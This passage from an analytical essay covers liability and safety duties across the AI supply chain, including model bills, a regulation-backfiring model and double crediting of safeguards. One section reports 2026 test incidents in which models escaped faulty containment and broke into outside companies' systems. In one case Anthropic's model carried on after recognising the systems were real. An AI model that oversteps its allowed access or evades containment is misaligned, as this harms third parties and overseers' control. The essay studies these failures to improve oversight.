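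The developer may not be the right equivalent of a nuclear operator, which runs the plant. When D hosts its model, it both designs and runs the system, like a reactor maker that also operated the plant. But P1 decides who can use the product, which is part of the operator's job. If D publishes its weights and another company runs them, D looks more like the reactor maker, and a nuclear-style rule would release D and charge the company that runs the model.

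The limit on liability weakens the incentive too. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that would cost $1 billion, if only party 1 is liable and the law caps its liability at $400 million, its effort falls from 1 to 0.4 and the yearly total rises from 45 to 46.8. An insurer that monitored party 1 could make up for some of this, but it would pay no more than the cap, so it would also have too little reason to prevent the other $600 million in harm. A cap makes insurance possible, and Trout accepts that liability cannot replace regulation.

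The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a newer model bill for American states, leaves out both the cap and the compulsory insurance. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in training and that control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. Such a developer would be strictly liable for any catastrophic harm the model causes, and could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously. Frontier developers that contributed to the same model, for instance when one trained it and another improved it, would be jointly and severally liable.

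Deployers, cloud providers, suppliers of components and users are exempt, as long as they are not under common control with the developer. A cloud company that manages a developer's training or releases from day to day could not use the exemption. The bill also differs from nuclear law on what exemption means:

| | Nuclear conventions | Trout's proposal | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Plant operator | Frontier developer | Every frontier developer in the model's chain |
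| Other companies | Released | Released | Released only from this Act |
| Limit on damages | Allowed | Yes | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | Yes | No |

Victims could still sue P1 for negligence or over a defective product, so P1 would keep some reason to check its customers. If P1 were completely free of liability, D would have to do the checking or persuade P1 to do it.

If D and E were both large enough, D would answer for 9 units of risk and E for 1, as in the maker account. That covers all 10, but only for catastrophes that meet the bill's definition, which requires at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's law, but might fall below every threshold in the bill. A developer that trained a dangerous model with fewer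 than 10^26 operations would also escape liability under the bill. If a developer published a model's weights, its liability would end five years after the release, although the weights would still be available.

The bill would also void any contract term that makes a company such as P1 cover a developer's losses under the Act, so D could not recover those losses from P1 even if P1's careless checks had allowed the catastrophe. D could still require the checks in its contract, but could not easily see how carefully P1 did them.

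Curl and Rozenshtein's broader objection to developer liability is that many harms are not within the developer's sole control. If hundreds of applications use an open-source model, they think it may be unfair to blame its creators when one application fails. The bill's justification for developer liability is that no amount of reasonable care can remove the danger and that a few developers profit from it. This is a good reason to make developers pay, but it does not show that they can always prevent harm at the lowest cost, and it would be a weak reason to excuse a negligent deployer.

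The bill also does not ensure that the victims are paid in full. If D could not afford the damages, the victims would not be fully compensated unless another frontier developer had contributed to the model. Under the bill, they could not claim the rest from K, even if K were the richest company in the chain.

The Institute seems to see a place for both approaches. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion bill, would treat frontier models as products and allow joint and several liability across the AI value chain. Some legislators would rather shield developers. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in the Senate in February, would free a developer from liability for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Someone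 harmed by such a developer's negligence would have to look for another company to sue, and might find that no other company was at fault.

### Safety rules for one company only

Governments also use safety requirements, which set how safe a company's product must be instead of charging the company for harm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari used a model to show that applying the cheapest-preventer principle to these requirements can backfire. In the model, one company develops a general-purpose system and a second adapts it for a particular use, as a deployer might.

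*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator, a developer and a deployer. The regulator first announces minimum levels of safety for either company or both. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make the system, and the deployer can make it safer still before selling it. Customers pay more for a safer product. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

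A simple version with invented numbers shows the effect. Revenue is 2 for each unit of safety in the final product, and the companies always split it equally. Making the product safer by x units costs x², whichever company does it:

developer's profit = final safety − (safety the developer builds)²

deployer's profit = final safety − (safety the deployer adds)²

Without rules, the developer builds 0.5 units of safety, because going further would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The deployer adds another 0.5 for the same reason. Total safety is 1, and each company earns 0.75.

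Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.9. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule makes it less safe. The developer knows that the deployer has to reach 0.9 whatever it starts with, so the developer builds no safety and earns 0.9 instead of 0.75. The deployer has to provide all the safety itself, which costs 0.81 and leaves it a profit of 0.09. It complies because that is still better than leaving the market. Any minimum between 0.75 and 1 also makes the product less safe.

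| Minimum safety required | Built by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deployer 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Developer 0.6, deployer 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Safety requirements for both companies make the product safer and both companies richer. Without them, each company ignores the half of the extra revenue from its safety work that goes to the other, so both do too little. An even split of a loss gives too weak an incentive for the same reason. With both requirements, each company does more and benefits from the other's work.

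Laufer and colleagues found the backfiring effect across a wide range of settings. In one example, three companies adapted one developer's system. A requirement on the three companies alone made two of their products less safe and reduced the combined safety of all three products. A requirement on the developer alone made all three products slightly safer. Requirements on both the developer and the companies kept that improvement and made the least safe product safer still. A strong enough requirement on the deployer alone can also raise safety, but the developer then takes most of the profit.

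A fixed minimum causes this effect, but a charge for harm would not in the simple version above. Suppose the regulator charged the deployer 0.5 for every unit by which the final safety fell short of 2. The deployer would add 0.75 instead of 0.5. The developer would still build 0.5, because each unit it built would still increase the final safety, and so its revenue, by a full unit. The final safety would be 1.25. This assumes that the companies keep splitting the revenue equally, although a deployer that had to pay the charge would probably ask for a larger share.

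The model leaves out the people outside the market, who would suffer most in a catastrophe. It assumes companies invest in safety only because their customers pay for it. That is realistic for chatbot reliability, but P1's customers would not pay much to protect strangers from an attack by another customer. If nobody paid for safety, the developer would invest nothing in it without regulation, so a requirement on the deployer could not make it invest less. Laufer and colleagues find the effect where, without regulation, the developer would have invested in safety and the deployer would have made a profit.

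The deployer in the model can only add safety, but a real deployer can also remove it, as the experiment with ten harmful examples showed. The model also treats safety as a single quantity, so the deployer's work can fully replace the developer's. In practice, checking customers' identities does not replace training an AI model to refuse dangerous requests. If P1 could not make up for safeguards that D left out, P1 could not meet the requirement and D would lose a customer. D would then have less to gain from leaving the work to P1.

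In the model, the regulator can also measure safety exactly and punish anyone who falls short. A real regulator could check whether P1 screened its customers more easily than whether P1's product had reached a certain probability of catastrophe. It might therefore have to set separate requirements for what each company does, such as identity checks for P1, tests of the AI model for D and protection of the weights for K. D would then have less opportunity to leave its share to P1, because one company's work would not count towards another's requirement.

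## When two parties take credit for the same safeguard

The GHG Protocol's *Land Sector and Removals Standard and Guidance* (2026) lets several companies report the same emissions in scope 3 but does not let two take credit for the same reduction. Its example is a coffee plantation whose shade trees absorb carbon dioxide. The coffee's manufacturers, distributors and retailers can all include the absorbed carbon in their scope 3 accounts. But if the plantation sells the carbon as a credit and the buyer uses it to offset its own emissions, nobody else may count that carbon towards a target.

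Suppose company A cuts its emissions by a tonne and sells the credit to company B, which then emits a tonne more than its target allows. If A still counts the reduction towards its own target, both companies will seem to have met their targets, although together they have emitted a tonne too much.

Double crediting occurs when two parties each subtract the effect of the same safeguard from their risk estimates. This makes the total too low, so a regulator may allow more risk than the budget permits, whereas double counting makes the regulator too strict.

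### One filter, two credits

Suppose that a product with no safeguards would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that D runs a filter that would stop 90% of these catastrophes:

remaining risk = 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

If D and P1 both list a filter that stops 90%, and an analyst who doesn't know it is the same filter multiplies the two credits, the stated risk falls to 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true figure. If K and C listed the filter too, the stated risk would be 1 in a million, a thousandth of the true figure. By comparison, adding up four accounts that all list one pathway overstates its risk fourfold.

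Two parties could take credit for the same safeguard without any dishonesty. P1 might advertise a safety feature that only sends each request to D's filter. Or P1 might start from D's estimate without knowing that D had already subtracted the filter's effect. In the example chain, the pathway through P1's product has a risk of 4 (in units of 1 in 10,000 per year). If that 4 already allows for D's filter and P1 subtracts the filter again, P1 will report 0.4, and direct risk will add up to 6.4 instead of 10. A regulator with a risk budget of 10 might then approve new products with a risk of 3.6, which would bring the true total to 13.6.

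Double crediting can also occur when everyone's estimates are correct. Suppose D improves its filter and the risk through P1's product falls from 4 to 2. D uses the 2 units freed in the budget to expand its internal use, and P1 uses the same 2 units to launch a risky new feature. The total is now 12. The GHG Protocol calls the equivalent mistake double use, because one credit counts towards two parties' targets. It lists two other forms: double issuance, where one reduction produces two credits, and double claiming, where two parties both claim the right to one reduction.

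D and P1 could still both advertise the filter, as long as only one of them is allowed to take more risk because of it. Similarly, under the carbon rules, a company that pays for a reduction elsewhere does not need an exclusive claim to it if it does not count the reduction against its own emissions.

### Two filters that fail together

P1 could build a second filter of its own. If each filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But some requests might get past both filters for the same reason. Suppose that a fifth of each filter's misses have a common cause. Both filters then always miss 2% of requests together, and each misses another 8% independently:

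missed by both = 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6%

Reliability engineers use a similar calculation, called the beta-factor model, for backup equipment such as the spare pumps in a nuclear plant. The table applies it to the product with a 1 in 100 risk:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by both filters | Remaining yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A tenth | 1.8% | about 1 in 5,500 |
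| A fifth | 2.6% | about 1 in 3,800 |
| Half | 5.3% | about 1 in 1,900 |
| All | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, the second filter adds nothing. Crediting one filter twice is the same mistake as using the first row when the last row applies.

The common cause also limits how far further work can reduce the combined miss rate. If both companies halved their filters' miss rates to 5%, but the common cause still accounted for 2 percentage points of that, both filters would miss 0.02 + 0.03², or about 2.1%. A third filter with the same weakness would bring the original 2.6% down to about 2.05%, and adding more such filters could not bring it below 2%.

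Two AI filters could easily share a weakness. P1 might use D's model to judge requests, or both companies might buy training examples from the same supplier. Both might have tested their filters mostly in English. If both filters run on K's machines, one fault at K could disable both. Attackers also look for requests that get past every filter, so the two filters may miss the same requests more often in practice than in a test with randomly chosen requests.

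A different kind of safeguard usually helps more than a second filter. If P1 checks its customers' identities, a cleverly worded request won't get a criminal past that check. The two safeguards could still share a weakness, for example if an attacker stole the account of a trusted customer whose requests D's filter screened less strictly.

### When neither party acts

In a related error, both parties count a safeguard that does not exist. Suppose D leaves out the filter because it thinks P1 has one, and P1 leaves it out because it thinks D has one. Each reports a risk of 1 in 1,000, but the true risk is 1 in 100. This error is harder to find than a gap, because the pathway appears in both accounts. A regulator comparing them would see that they agree and might be reassured.

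Perhaps more often, both parties would do something, but less than they should. D might let its filter miss 30% of dangerous requests so that it refuses fewer harmless ones, and rely on P1 to catch the rest. If P1 did the same, each company could think its own decision sensible, but at least 9% of dangerous requests would get past both filters instead of 1%.

### The tests run by Irregular

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*, Irregular, a testing company based in Tel Aviv, operated the test environments in the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed and in one of OpenAI's. Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems. In all of these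 tests, the developer supplied the model and Irregular ran the environment that should have contained it. (OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was separate and began in OpenAI's own test environment.)

The companies gave different accounts of what happened. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had given its model internet access, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). Irregular said this was the same test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and its testing partner.

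The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of its incidents in late July, about two months after they happened, and felt that it did not have to disclose them. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google's reason was that the model's own safety mechanisms had stopped it. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) notes that Google was then one of the few large AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said that Google had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*.

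Meta's explanation concerns the safeguard that failed, and Google's concerns the one it says worked. Both could be accurate. But Gemini stopped in only three cases, and three successes out of three cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. Qazinform also reports that Anthropic's model carried on after recognising that the systems were real. A developer would need much more evidence before treating a model's restraint as a dependable backup for containment.

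Reports also differ on who found the Google incidents. The Irish Times and Qazinform say that Google was told in late July, and Qazinform names Irregular as the source. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* says that Google detected them itself. Both versions could be partly true. Detection is a safeguard, so if Google and Irregular both took credit for it, a reader might conclude that two monitoring systems had worked when there had been only one.

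Anthropic told its model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. This repeated what Anthropic believed about the environment but could not make it true, so it should not count as a second layer of containment. In *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, the Australian government warns organisations not to rely only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. Testers sometimes weaken or switch off those safeguards to find out what a model can do. A company that does this and still counts the model's refusals alongside containment is taking credit for a safeguard it has weakened or switched off.

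Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until they heard from Anthropic, so their own monitoring was not a reliable backup. SC Media also reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in one test scenario. An estimate of how often containment fails should count these disclosures as one fault, not one for each developer. Before the fault came to light, each developer could have listed an outside testing company as a safeguard without knowing that its rivals depended on the same set-up.

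### Giving each safeguard one owner

Carbon trading programmes prevent double crediting by giving every credit a serial number in a registry and retiring it after use. Without a registry, the parties have to rely on contracts. GHG Protocol describes Acorn, a programme that pays small coffee farmers for the carbon their trees absorb. Acorn records the plot behind each credit, forbids farmers from letting other programmes claim the same carbon and, where necessary, contacts other traders who buy from the same farmers.

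The parties in an AI chain could do something similar. D would register its filter under one number, and any account that subtracted the filter's effect would have to cite that number. A regulator could then strike out duplicates. The contract between D and P1 would name which company must keep the filter working and warn the other if it fails, making it harder for each to assume that the other was doing the work.

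A register would not settle how much credit each of two real filters deserves. Suppose the product's risk without safeguards is 100 units, where a unit is 1 in 10,000. Either filter alone would stop 90 units, so the two companies could claim 180 between them, more than the whole risk. Together the filters stop about 97.4 if a fifth of their misses have a common cause. If D's filter counts first, D gets 90 and P1 gets 7.4. If P1's counts first, P1 gets 90 and D gets 7.4. Carbon credits raise a similar question, because a project earns credit only for reductions beyond what would otherwise have happened. The simplest answer for a risk budget is to credit the two filters jointly and let the companies divide the credit by contract.

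Contracts can also cover too little. SC Media notes that a typical testing contract defines the targets, the forbidden systems and the conditions for stopping, on the assumption that the test environment works as both sides believe. The customer also depends on the testing company's own systems, which the contract may not mention. The article suggests that future contracts should cover them. Each test would also leave a record of its configuration, so that a customer could check months later whether a fault had affected its results. Such a record would have helped Irregular's customers afterwards, but somebody would still have had to check the configuration before the test.

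### Shared-responsibility tables

Cloud providers have long published tables that show which security tasks belong to the provider and which to the customer. The provider typically guards the buildings and machines, while the customer controls who can log in. Microsoft has published a version for AI, in which customers have more to do if they run their own model than if they buy a finished assistant. A table for the example chain might look like this:

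| Safeguard | D hosts its model on K's machines | P1 runs a published model on K's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the building | K | K |
| Protecting the weights from theft | D and K | Nobody, since they are public |
| Filtering dangerous requests | D | P1 |
| Checking customers' identities | P1 | P1 |
| Shutting down a misused product | P1, D or K | P1 or K |

The table shows that if P1 switches from D's hosted model to a published one, P1 has to provide the filter itself. Without a table, a small company might not notice this change, because its product would look the same to its customers.

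The rows that name several parties are the weak ones, because if P1, D and K can all shut down a product, each may wait for another to do it. The table would have to state who acts first and how quickly the others must step in. Most shared-responsibility tables also describe only one provider and its customer. K's table would cover K and D, and D's would cover D and P1, but P1 might never see K's table. Each table could be complete and still leave a task in the chain that nobody performed.

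A table also shows who has a task, but not how well they do it. "D filters requests" is true whether the filter misses 1% or 50% of the requests it should block.

### Assumptions of use

Chip makers in the car industry list conditions, called assumptions of use, alongside a failure rate. Before relying on that rate, a carmaker has to confirm that its design meets each condition, or change the design.

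D could state that its filter misses 10% of dangerous requests if the requests are in English and P1 limits how many each account can send. Suppose P1 sells its product worldwide, 30% of dangerous requests arrive in other languages, and the filter misses 40% of those. The overall miss rate is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%, almost twice D's figure. If attackers learned about the weakness and all switched to those languages, the miss rate would be 40%. P1 could discover this if D listed its assumptions, but not if D said only that the filter stops 90% of dangerous requests.

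Such a list would also show when neither party acts. If D writes that it assumes P1 filters requests, but P1 does not, P1 has to build a filter or tell D that it has none.

Assumptions about AI are harder to write down than assumptions about a chip, because nobody knows all the conditions that affect a model's behaviour. These assumptions can also stop being true without anyone deciding to change anything. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes how an agent's behaviour can drift as it interacts with people and other systems, and adds that an agent from an outside developer may accept risks that its user would not. D would have to repeat its tests regularly and tell P1 when the results changed. P1 would have to repeat its own tests when it gave the model a new tool, and tell D when the results changed.

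### Documents for customers

The carbon rules also suggest what D should send P1. When a farm sells credits, GHG Protocol has it give its customers two figures. In one example, a farm emits 200 tonnes a year after making reductions of 100 tonnes, which it has sold as credits. It reports 200 tonnes as its physical emissions and 300 as the figure to use for climate targets. A customer that buys half of the farm's crops then records 100 tonnes of physical emissions and uses 150 for its targets, so that it does not take credit for a reduction that somebody else has bought.

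D could likewise tell P1 which filter it uses and give its estimates with and without that filter, for example 4 and 40. P1 would then know not to lower the 4 again for the same filter. It could still take credit for its own identity checks, but only for catastrophes that the filter would miss and the checks would prevent.

Existing documents, such as model cards and bills of materials, are not designed to show which company runs each safeguard, how often it fails or which other safeguards share its weaknesses. A model card describes how well a model performs and what it is for, and Sheh and Geappen compare it to the nutrition label on food. Bills of materials do not focus on performance or intended use. A British project called TAIBOM aims to document the whole AI supply chain and to check claims about the quality of its systems, but Sheh and Geappen found that it had so far considered only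 a single neural network.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers are wider for AI agents, and that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of fragmented responsibility. P1 might receive an accurate description of D's filter and still have nobody to tell it whether the two companies' safeguards are enough together.

### Evidence from another company

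A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required one for every offshore oil platform. In the example chain, P1's safety case would have to cite D's evidence about the filter, and D's might cite P1's identity checks.

Two companies can reasonably take credit for the same safeguard if each cites the other's evidence, but not if each cites only the other's conclusion. A developer might argue that its model is safe because a deployer has found its product safe, while the deployer argues that its product is safe because the developer has found the model safe. Both safety cases could pass an audit if different auditors read them. A regulator should therefore read the cases together and trace each claim back to a test.

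The evidence also has to match the system in use. D's test may be out of date if D has since updated the model, and it may not apply if P1 has changed the instructions it sends to the model. If an outside company ran the test, a fault in its set-up could undermine every safety case that cites the result. If P1, D and K all cite the same test, a regulator has only one piece of evidence.

Confidentiality makes much of this checking impossible. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason companies do not pass on what they know about risks. Without D's test results, P1 cannot tell which requests D's filter misses, so it cannot design its own filter to catch them. P1 may not know whether the two filters were trained on the same data. A testing company that works for several rival developers may also be unable to tell one of them about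 a problem it found in another's test.

D has good reasons for some of this secrecy. A list of the requests its filter misses would help attackers, and P1 might not keep it safe. But even complete openness would not reveal every risk, because a supplier may not know that it has created one, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes.

A neutral tester could solve part of the problem by sending the same 1,000 dangerous requests through both filters and reporting only how many got past both. D and P1 would not have to show each other anything. About 10 requests should get past both filters if the misses were independent, and about 26 if a fifth of them had a common cause, a large enough difference to detect with 1,000 requests. The result would cover only the kinds of request the tester had thought of, and if the same tester worked for most of the industry, its blind spots would become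 another common cause of misses.
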